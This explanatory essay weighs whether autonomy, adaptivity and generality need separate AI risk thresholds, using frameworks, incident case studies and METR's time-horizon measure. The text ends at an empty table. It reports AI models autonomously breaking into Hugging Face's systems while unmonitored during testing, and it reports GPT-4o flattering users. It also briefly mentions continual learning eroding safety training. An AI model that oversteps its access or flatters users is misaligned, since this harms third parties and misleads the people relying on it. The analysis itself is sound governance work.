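# Treating autonomy, adaptivity and generality as separate axes of AI risk

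## What are autonomy, adaptivity and generality, and why consider them separately?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in autonomy (how long they work without a person watching), adaptivity (how much they change once people start using them) and generality (how many kinds of job they can do). Most existing rules on dangerous AI, both company policies and laws, are instead based on how capable a model is or how much computation went into training it. Whether the rules should also set a limit on each of the three properties is an open question, and the answer depends first on whether the properties can vary independently.

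Autonomy is how long and how consequentially a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. A robotic lawn mower is quite autonomous for a household machine, because it cuts grass all afternoon while its owner is out. But it isn't general, because it only cuts grass, and a basic one isn't adaptive, because it mows the same way every summer.

Adaptivity is how much a system's behaviour changes after release because of the data it receives in use. As a small example, a phone keyboard that learns its owner's slang will, after a year, suggest words that its makers never put there. But it only suggests words, and the owner still decides which to accept.

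Generality is how many distinct kinds of task a system performs competently. A plain chatbot with no tools can translate a letter, explain a tax form and find the bug in a program. It acts only when someone sends it a message, and it remembers nothing from one conversation to the next.

### Capability, systems and permission

Capability is how hard a task a system can do in a given domain, whereas generality is how many domains it can work in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) illustrates the difference with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can do nothing else and does not act on its own. The same document imagines a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver, and rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because the car can only drive. But that rating covers only one kind of harm.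 The car could still run someone over, so a low score for generality should not cancel a high score for autonomy.

It also matters whether a rule applies to a model or to a system. The model is the trained network; the system is the model together with its tools, memory, permissions and interface. *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows that a system can adapt while its model stays the same. The experiment paired a frozen model, whose weights do not change after release, with an external memory that stored feedback from earlier attempts at simulated banking tasks. Standard testing clears memory between attempts, so the system cannot learn from one to the next. In this experiment, the memory started empty and persisted through four trials of each task, and the system learned. The accumulated memory also transferred to other models. A regulator who checked only whether the weights had changed would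 have missed this adaptivity.

The last distinction is between being able to act alone and having permission to. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a choice developers make. In their example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. When the user is an "operator", the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports while the user plans the work. When the user is a "consultant", the agent plans and carries out the research and comes back for feedback. At the highest level of autonomy, the user is an "observer".

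Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the same idea into a company procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, from C1 to C5. The rating limits how much freedom the agent may have, from A1 ("hands on") to A5 ("mind off"), but the company then chooses the actual level based on risk, reversibility and who will answer for mistakes. The paper compares the agent to an employee who could do a job unaided but still needs a signature. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, where people either do the work themselves or supervise it.

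A rule-maker can use the permission rating to judge what a system does in ordinary use, and the ability rating to judge what it could do if its permissions fail or a customer loosens them.

### Two meanings of adaptivity

Some of the literature uses "adapting" to mean learning an unfamiliar task from little experience. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence itself this way, as how efficiently a system acquires skills after allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark built on this definition, testers put a system into an environment it has never seen, count the moves it needs to solve it, and compare the count with a human baseline.

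Elsewhere, adapting means lasting change, where a system behaves differently next month because of what happened to it this month. *PotARCin* (2026), a study that uses puzzles from an earlier benchmark in the ARC series, explicitly distinguishes these meanings. It uses "skill acquisition" to mean inferring a rule within a single task, not continual learning.

A frozen model can learn quickly within a session without changing permanently. It can work out a puzzle in a dozen moves, but it has to start again in the next session. This quickness is a capability, and evaluators can test for it before release. Lasting change is harder to test for in advance because it has not happened yet, and it is the sense of adaptivity that matters for rules about released systems. The distinction is less clear when a session runs for weeks and keeps everything in its context, because what the system learned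 on the first day still affects what it does on the twentieth, with no stored memory and no change to the weights.

### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold is a stated level at which extra safeguards, reporting or a halt becomes due. There are four main kinds:

- A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used in training, as the EU AI Act does at 10<sup>25</sup>.
- A capability threshold concerns what a model is able to do, such as giving a science undergraduate significant help towards a chemical or biological weapon.
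- A usage threshold concerns how people deploy a model: what it has access to, how heavily they rely on it, how long it runs unsupervised.
- A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself, as US aviation rules do when they allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give compute, capability and risk thresholds different roles and leave out usage thresholds. Compute is a poor proxy for risk, but developers know it early, so it works as a first filter. Capability is a better proxy and serves as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk is what everyone cares about, but estimates of it are still too unreliable to settle a decision alone. Koessler et al. therefore suggest using risk thresholds mostly to decide where to set capability thresholds.

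Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes an example of a usage threshold in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One row of the policy's table covers AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The row also requires a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, so it combines usage with ability. A model that already had this capacity could come under the row without any improvement in ability, because the company had given it more of the work.

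A limit on autonomy could be a capability threshold, based on what a system can do alone, or a usage threshold, based on what its owners let it do alone. A limit on adaptivity is closer to a usage threshold, because someone has to decide to turn on memory or retraining.

### The argument for separation

The case for treating the properties separately runs roughly as follows.

1. Autonomy, adaptivity and generality can vary independently.
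2. Each does harm by its own route.
3. A test that detects harm by one route can miss harm by another.
4. A safeguard that blocks one route can leave another open.
5. So each property needs its own test and its own safeguard, and a stated level at which these become due.

The mower, the keyboard and the chatbot establish step 1, at least for simple systems. The three properties may not vary as freely in frontier systems, because developers tend to add tools, memory and breadth together.

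Autonomy is risky because errors can continue unchecked. When an agent only gives advice, a person can catch its mistakes before acting on them. According to Zheng and colleagues, as that person withdraws, failures become actions instead of bad advice, and once nobody supervises the steps, the only safeguards left are those the designers thought of beforehand. How much this matters depends on what the agent acts on. A programmer can undo a coding agent's change to a repository, but nobody can take back a control command already sent to a chemical plant.

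The risk from adaptivity is that a system's behaviour drifts from what the testers saw. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes two ways continual learning could make a safe model unsafe. Malicious users could feed it poisoned data, or it could accidentally lose its safety training while learning something else. Neither requires the system to run for long unsupervised or to be good at many things.

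Generality brings misuse and failure in domains that nobody tested. A specialised agent can do serious damage, but the damage tends to stay in its own field, and its testers know what that field is. Testers of a general system have to guess what users will ask of it.

Step 3 is strongest for adaptivity. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), which covers robots that keep learning after deployment, argues that a fixed test set measures performance at a single moment and reveals little about how a robot adapts when its surroundings or tasks change. It recommends evaluating the process of change itself. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the legal side. It says that the behaviour of a system that keeps learning on the market is "non-stationary by design", and that continuous monitoring with periodic reassessment suits such a system better than repeated full certification.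 Neither a broader test at release nor a longer unsupervised trial would help assess these later changes.

Step 4 holds less well, because some safeguards work on several routes at once. A sandbox, which restricts what an agent can touch, contains the damage from both a runaway error and a drifted system, and a good monitor might catch both. The *Singapore Consensus* still matches different remedies to different properties, with sandboxing to limit autonomy and machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's knowledge of hazardous subjects, to limit generality. Unlearning is an odd fit, though, since removing a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens leaves it general in every other respect.

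The largest jump is from there to step 5. Separate tests do not require separate thresholds, because an assessor could run three tests and combine the results into one judgement. There is some reason to do so, since the *Singapore Consensus* rates systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence as the hardest to control. If the danger lies mostly in the combination, strict limits on each property would restrict even autonomous lawn mowers, while loose ones would miss a system that was fairly high on everything. But a rule that applied only when every property was high would also miss real dangers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses catastrophic risk along its own five dimensions, warns against reading them as a checklist, because a system with little autonomy could still assist a harmful user.

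### Agentic profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is the fullest attempt to describe AI agents along several axes. It uses four, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction, and efficacy is the power to affect an environment. Goal complexity is how intricate an aim the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks and domains in which it operates.

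| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Constrained impact through people, or intermediate in a simulation | One goal, longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
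| 3 | Most tasks alone, with human input on critical decisions | Constrained physical impact, intermediate through people, or comprehensive in a simulation | Subgoals, pursued directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks alone in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive through people | Many subgoals to balance and order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks, no oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Generates its own goals without bound | All human cognitive domains |

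The efficacy column combines how much an agent can change with how much its surroundings matter, so an agent with slight power over physical objects scores the same as one with complete power over a simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then profile four systems: AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as control of a web browser; and a Waymo self-driving car.

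| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Adding up each system's levels to make a single scale would put the car and Claude close together, at 14 and 13. But the car scores high because it acts alone in traffic, and Claude because it works across many subjects, so a regulator would want quite different things from their makers. AlphaGo has the same autonomy as Claude but can affect only the outcome of a game. Three of the six possible pairs of systems have no overall order, because each system ranks higher than the other on at least one axis. For instance, the car outranks ChatGPT-3.5 on every axis except generality, so any single ranking of the two depends on how much weight generality gets.

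These scores are the authors' judgements, and some could have been different. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it cannot change the rules of Go, but someone who treated its mastery of the board as comprehensive control would give it 3 on the same scale. The authors call for better metrics. Much of this uncertainty does not weaken the case for profiles, since no plausible rescoring would make a chatbot as autonomous as a driverless taxi.

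Each axis also points to a different kind of oversight. Periodic review may be enough for an agent at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Efficacy determines how strict the safety requirements should be. Complex goals make it harder to check that an agent is doing what people wanted. Generality affects whether rules for a single sector are enough or whether they need to apply across sectors.

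Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools, memory or a new deployment can change an agent's profile while the underlying model stays the same, and they suggest reappraising each deployment regularly. They have no axis for adaptivity, though. They count memory towards goal complexity, because it lets an agent pursue aims that take time, and any other change after release appears only when somebody redraws the profile.

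### Other choices of axes

The UK government took a different approach in its 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It defined AI by adaptivity and autonomy, on the grounds that each creates its own difficulty for regulators. It argued that adaptivity makes outcomes hard to explain, while autonomy makes it hard to say who is responsible for them. This is an official precedent for separating the two. However, the white paper's definition of adaptivity is broad enough to include the original training, so an image generator that never changes after release still counts as adaptive.

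Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways of evaluating agents under five headings: autonomy, learning and adaptation, environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. The five dimensions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* are capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Autonomy appears in both lists, adaptivity only in the first, and generality in neither.

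Accounts of AI often treat adaptivity as part of another property. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* describes generality as "broad scope and adaptability". An influential scheme by Morris and colleagues, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, counts the ability to learn new skills as part of being general. In ExxonMobil's capability levels, adaptation appears only at the top level, C5, as one of the things an agent needs to run a whole operation.

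This makes some sense, because a system that can learn new tasks will probably end up doing more of them. But it ties adaptivity to breadth, and many systems change without taking on new tasks. A fraud detector that retrains every night on one bank's transactions would stay at the bottom of any generality scale, even if its decisions came to differ greatly from the ones its testers approved.

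## Has one of the three caused harm without the others?

The argument for separate thresholds assumes that each property causes harm in its own way. Past incidents support this well for autonomy, less firmly for adaptivity and hardly at all for generality. A trading program that did a single task and did not learn lost its owner $460 million in 45 minutes. The systems that caused harm by learning also acted without human approval, so it is harder to tell which property was responsible. In the best recent example of harm from a general system, people carried out nearly all the important steps.

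A property can be present in an incident without causing the harm. One way to check is to imagine the same system with less of that property and everything else unchanged, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. For most incidents the answer is an educated guess, because nobody can rerun them.

### Autonomy: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. While processing 212 small customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

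The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, traced the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop trading once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the software to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When trading opened on 1 August, the switch activated Power Peg on that server, and without its counter it kept buying and selling long after the customers' orders were complete.

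Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding the limit did not stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the new position came from.

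Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router went on trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The harm also reached other investors. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%, so some investors paid more than they should have and some paid less. Knight's own losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

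SMARS was very narrow software, and it did not adapt. Its behaviour changed that morning only because Knight's staff had changed its code. It was also not AI in the modern sense, which makes the case easier to interpret because no unusual capability was involved.

Human mistakes caused the malfunction, but most of the loss resulted from the system's autonomy. If a clerk had had to approve each order, the missing counter would still have produced duplicates, but the clerk would have questioned them within minutes. The SEC wrote more generally that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

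The incident lasted just forty-five minutes, though, so a threshold that counted only hours of unsupervised running would have missed SMARS, even though it would have included a robotic lawn mower. The harm depended on how much the router could do before a person could intervene, and it was making roughly 1,500 trades a second with real money. Having people watch wasn't enough, since senior staff were watching from the start. An automatic cap on the firm's total position would have limited the damage even with nobody watching, and the SEC faulted Knight under its market-access rule for not having one.

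### Adaptivity: Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with a teenage persona, on Twitter. Ingram (2016) in *Fortune* described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. Tay began posting racist and sexist messages almost at once, including a denial of the Holocaust and insults to a female game developer. Microsoft deleted the worst posts, then took Tay offline in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

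The harm was real but small next to Knight's. People read abuse, some of them were its targets, and Microsoft was embarrassed.

Tay was adaptive by design, and Microsoft first blamed the learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Ethics Unwrapped describes an exchange that fits this explanation. A user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, but said he wasn't sure. Tay was soon posting the claim as fact.

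But Tay also had a "repeat after me" option, which let users make it repeat their words without any learning. A tester could have found that weakness before launch by typing the phrase followed by a slur, but no test of the launch version could have shown what Tay would learn from users later in the day. It's unclear how many of the offensive posts came from each source.

Autonomy also played a part, because Tay's posts went straight to the public. If an employee had had to approve each one, Tay could have learned the same things and nobody outside Microsoft would have seen the abuse. So adaptivity probably produced some of the abuse, and the lack of review made it public. Generality contributed little, since Tay could chat about many subjects but did nothing else.

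### Adaptivity: pricing algorithms in simulation

Experiments on pricing software give stronger evidence, because researchers can change one feature at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had a simple learning algorithm set prices for each of two simulated sellers in the same market. The algorithms were not instructed to cooperate, could not message each other, and started with no knowledge of the market.

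The algorithms used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates how much profit every possible price will bring in every situation, counting future profit as well as today's. The sellers could choose among 15 prices, running from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. The "situation" was the pair of prices the two had charged in the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period the algorithm updates the entry for the price it has just tried:

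new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

In this formula, *s* is the situation and *a* is the price. The learning rate α sets how far a new result overrides old ones, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, sets how much future profit counts. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever price had the highest estimate.

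Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a ratio they call the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Profit gain is 0% under full competition and 100% when the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. The study covered 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 runs for each. Average profit gains ranged from 70% to 90%.

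The algorithms kept prices high by retaliating against price cuts. When one cut its price, the other did too, and after a while both gradually raised their prices again. A cut therefore brought a brief gain followed by a period of low profits, and each algorithm learned by trial and error that undercutting was unprofitable. The effect weakened with three or four sellers, but much of it remained.

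Two variations help to show that learning by itself did not push prices up. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the algorithms gave little weight to the future, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Even that figure overstates the effect, since the gaps between the 15 permitted prices could account for a gain of up to about 12%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. The same learning process led to high prices when retaliation was possible and worthwhile, but prices stayed roughly competitive when the algorithms could not retaliate.

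Adaptivity is an unusual kind of cause here, because a programmer could write the retaliating strategy by hand with the same result for customers. But learning can produce the strategy without anyone intending it. That matters legally because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, competition law usually targets explicit agreements between firms, and these sellers had none.

Whether the algorithm is still learning also matters less than one might expect. Freezing both algorithms once their strategies had settled would have left prices high. A company could also train such software in a simulator and sell it as a finished product. The software would have no adaptivity, in the sense of change after release, and a test before sale could catch the problem.

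The algorithms set prices without human approval, so they were also autonomous. But requiring approval might not have prevented much of the harm. The clerk at Knight would have objected because Knight was losing money. A sales manager reviewing these prices would see healthy profits and have little reason to object, since the extra money comes from customers.

The experiment had no real customers, which is an obvious weakness. The algorithms also learned slowly. With settings in the middle of the range, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about 19 months at one price change a minute. However, the researchers deliberately chose slow learners for simplicity, and prices began to rise long before the algorithms settled.

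### Adaptivity: German petrol stations

Something similar may have cost real drivers money. Pricing software that used AI became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used Germany's detailed data on petrol prices to study what happened to the stations' margins, the gap between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges.

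The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for its traces. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's authors, list four signs:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to rivals
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

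The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations in other ways, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. The researchers instead estimated the software's effect using adoption across each station's brand. Head offices sometimes help their stations pay for new technology, so a station is more likely to adopt when many others of its brand do, whatever its local conditions. By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The increase in petrol prices was much smaller, because the margin is a small part of the pump price. The estimate could be wrong if the brands that promoted the software changed something else about their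 pricing at the same time.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors. If the software had only made stations better at setting prices, margins should also have risen at stations with no local rivals. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only when every station adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put the increase there at almost 40%. Stations in those markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price increases did not change. This pattern looks like the retaliation in the simulations.

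The pattern is more certain than the exact figures. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported a 9% increase overall and a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted. The later figures are higher, but the direction and the importance of full adoption are the same.

It is unclear whether learning raised the margins. Developers say their products learn continuously from sales, but they disclose little about how the software works. They also report that a large majority of customers let it run without human intervention, so these systems were autonomous as well as apparently adaptive.

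Fast automatic reactions might have been enough to raise prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, built a model in which even simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can make prices rise. A station owner gains little by cutting the price if the station across the road will match it within minutes. If this explains the increase, the harm came from speed and automation, and a system with fixed rules could have caused it. Alternatively, if several stations in a town used the same software, and it drew on data from all of them, it could have coordinated their prices without any of them learning to retaliate. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software in use, which would help to settle the question.

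The petrol study therefore shows that pricing software probably did harm without generality, but it can't separate the effects of adaptivity from those of autonomy. The simulations separate them better, but the harm in them is only simulated.

### Generality: two influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI described two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Both used ChatGPT as an assistant.

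The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. It publicly focused on the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region, but the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published work themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that they also used it to report to their bosses.

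The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles in their names to real publications. ChatGPT polished the articles, drafted pitches to editors and wrote batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

The harm is hard to measure because the evidence concerns the campaigns' reach, and nobody knows how many readers changed their minds. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for fact-checkers and officials to deny them. The Iranian operators placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook, but their social media comments attracted little attention. OpenAI gave the campaigns severity scores of 4 and 5 out of 6. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, noted that the company had never before reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

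ChatGPT's generality was useful in these campaigns because people could use the same product to forge a document, flatter an editor and summarise the week's work for a superior, in several languages. Its autonomy was low, because people chose the targets, gave the instructions and dealt with the outside world. Nothing in the accounts suggests that lasting changes in the model's behaviour played a part.

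Still, generality seems to have made the work easier rather than caused the harm. If the operators had used separate narrow tools to translate, edit articles and write comments, the work would have been slower and more annoying, but most of it would have gone ahead. OpenAI reached a similar view. Antoniuk quotes it as saying that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with some of the work made easier. The company has an interest in playing down its product's contribution, but the details support its view. Much of the deception relied on false identities and unwitting staff, neither of which required AI.

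A stronger example for generality would be harm in a domain that testers had not thought to check, since that is the kind of harm the argument for separate thresholds is about. Propaganda doesn't fit, because AI companies have looked for it for years.

### A borderline case: the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it had begun to flatter them. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a slight push towards bad decisions could have affected many of them, though nobody has a reliable count of the harm.

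In its account of the failure, OpenAI said it had trained the update partly on a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. The company believed that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

Whether this counts as adaptivity depends on whether one treats OpenAI's training process as part of the system. OpenAI collected ratings, trained a new version, tested it and released it with its weights fixed, so the model did not learn from each conversation as Tay did. Over several months, however, this process changed ChatGPT as a product in response to how people used it.

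OpenAI had a chance to stop the change before release and missed it. The model did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The flattery was already present in the version they tested, so a better test could have found it. Tay, by contrast, learned to be abusive from strangers after its release, so the abuse was not there for earlier tests to find.

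The case therefore gives only weak support to a special threshold for adaptivity. A rule that covered only models whose weights change after release would not have applied to it, but an ordinary requirement to test for flattery might have. The updated model also did little that would count as autonomous, since it gave advice and people decided whether to act on it. Its generality spread the flattery across more subjects, including users' businesses and their health, but a chatbot that discussed only one of these could have flattered its users just as badly.

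### High on none of the three: a drug-discovery model

Some dangerous systems have little autonomy, adaptivity or generality. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reported that a model built to help find medicines took less than six hours to generate about 40,000 molecules that it rated as likely to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons.

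The model worked only on molecules, so its generality was very low, and it did not change through use. It ran unattended for a few hours, but it only produced a list. People had set the task and would have had to carry out every later step, so making the system less autonomous would have changed almost nothing.

Nobody made any of the molecules, and no one came to harm. To turn the list of candidates into a weapon, someone would still have to find out which ones worked and then produce them. But the danger, though limited, came from the model's capability in one hazardous field. The model would have fallen below separate thresholds for autonomy, adaptivity and generality, so those thresholds could add to a capability threshold but not replace it.

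### A combined case: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. According to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), the models acted autonomously. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

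No single property explains this. An equally unsupervised model that was bad at hacking would have failed, and an equally skilled one that needed permission for each step would probably have been refused. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Generality may have mattered less, since a specialist hacking model could presumably have done the same damage. Adaptivity is hard to assess because the model was unreleased.

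### The cases side by side

The ratings are rough, and they describe each system as people were using it at the time.

| Case | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality | Size of harm | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | High | None | Very low | Over $460 million lost in about 45 minutes | Autonomy, which magnified a human error |
| Tay, 2016 | Medium | High | Low | Abusive posts for less than a day | Learning in part, released by a lack of review |
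| Simulated pricing, 2020 | High | High | Very low | None; profits 70–90% of the way to monopoly | Learning, where retaliation was possible |
| German petrol stations, from 2017 | High in most cases | Probably high | Very low | Margins up by roughly 15%, and by almost 40% in small markets where all adopted | Pricing software, through learning or fast reactions |
| Influence campaigns, reported 2026 | Low | None reported | High | Nearly 100 planted articles, plus forged documents | People, with help from a general tool |
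| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Low | Borderline | High | Flattery of a very large number of users for a few days | Training on user ratings, and tests that missed the result |
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | Low | None | Very low | None | Capability in a hazardous field |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | High | Unclear | High | A break-in at another company | Autonomy combined with hacking capability |

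Eight cases can show that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Most were chosen because one property was much stronger than another, so a random sample of incidents would probably contain more mixtures. The cases also can't be used to estimate how likely a highly autonomous system is to do harm, because they leave out the many automated trading systems that have run for years without large losses.

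The clearest examples come from simple systems, such as an order router and a petrol-pricing program. Frontier safety frameworks are not written with such systems in mind, and the properties are hardest to separate in the one incident that involves frontier agents. Someone who thinks that autonomy, generality and capability will increasingly arrive together could accept every row of the table and still doubt that separate thresholds are worth the trouble.

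The record is also skewed towards harms that become public. Knight's loss was impossible to hide, but the petrol margins were discovered only because Germany collects the prices and economists spent years analysing them. The influence campaigns are public because OpenAI chose to report them. A system that drifts would probably cause slow harm spread thinly over many people, which is hard to notice, so adaptivity may have caused more damage than the known cases suggest.

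The causes were less obvious before the accident than they look in hindsight. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the SEC's rule, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 another of Knight's systems had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and the firm had fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send out bad orders. Someone rating Knight's systems for dangerous autonomy in July 2012 might well have put a program that split up small customer orders near the bottom of the list.

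## How is long unsupervised operation measured?

The best-known measure of AI autonomy, the time horizon, estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish by itself. Knight's order router would have scored zero on it, since it could not have done any of the test's tasks. Other measures record how long people leave a system to work without approving its steps, and the router would have scored near the top on those. A threshold on autonomy could use either kind of measure, and the choice can determine whether a system exceeds it.

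### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method in five steps.

1. METR assembles a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, an average that a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary one. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
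3. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task.
4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR rescores them.
5. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracketed term is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor, which is about 2.7 when *b* is 1.

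The horizon is measured in the time a person would need for a task, though people often misread it as the agent's running time. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, so a model with a four-hour horizon might need less than an hour for a four-hour task. The human times also come from testers who are new to the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. A person who already knew the code would often be quicker.

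### The success rate changes the answer

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1. To find its horizon at another success rate *p*, solve the equation for *t*:

t = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / b)

At 80%, the odds p / (1 − p) are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. So *t* is 4 × 2^(−1.39), or roughly 1.5 hours. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, the logarithm is about 4.6, and *t* falls to 10 minutes.

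| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
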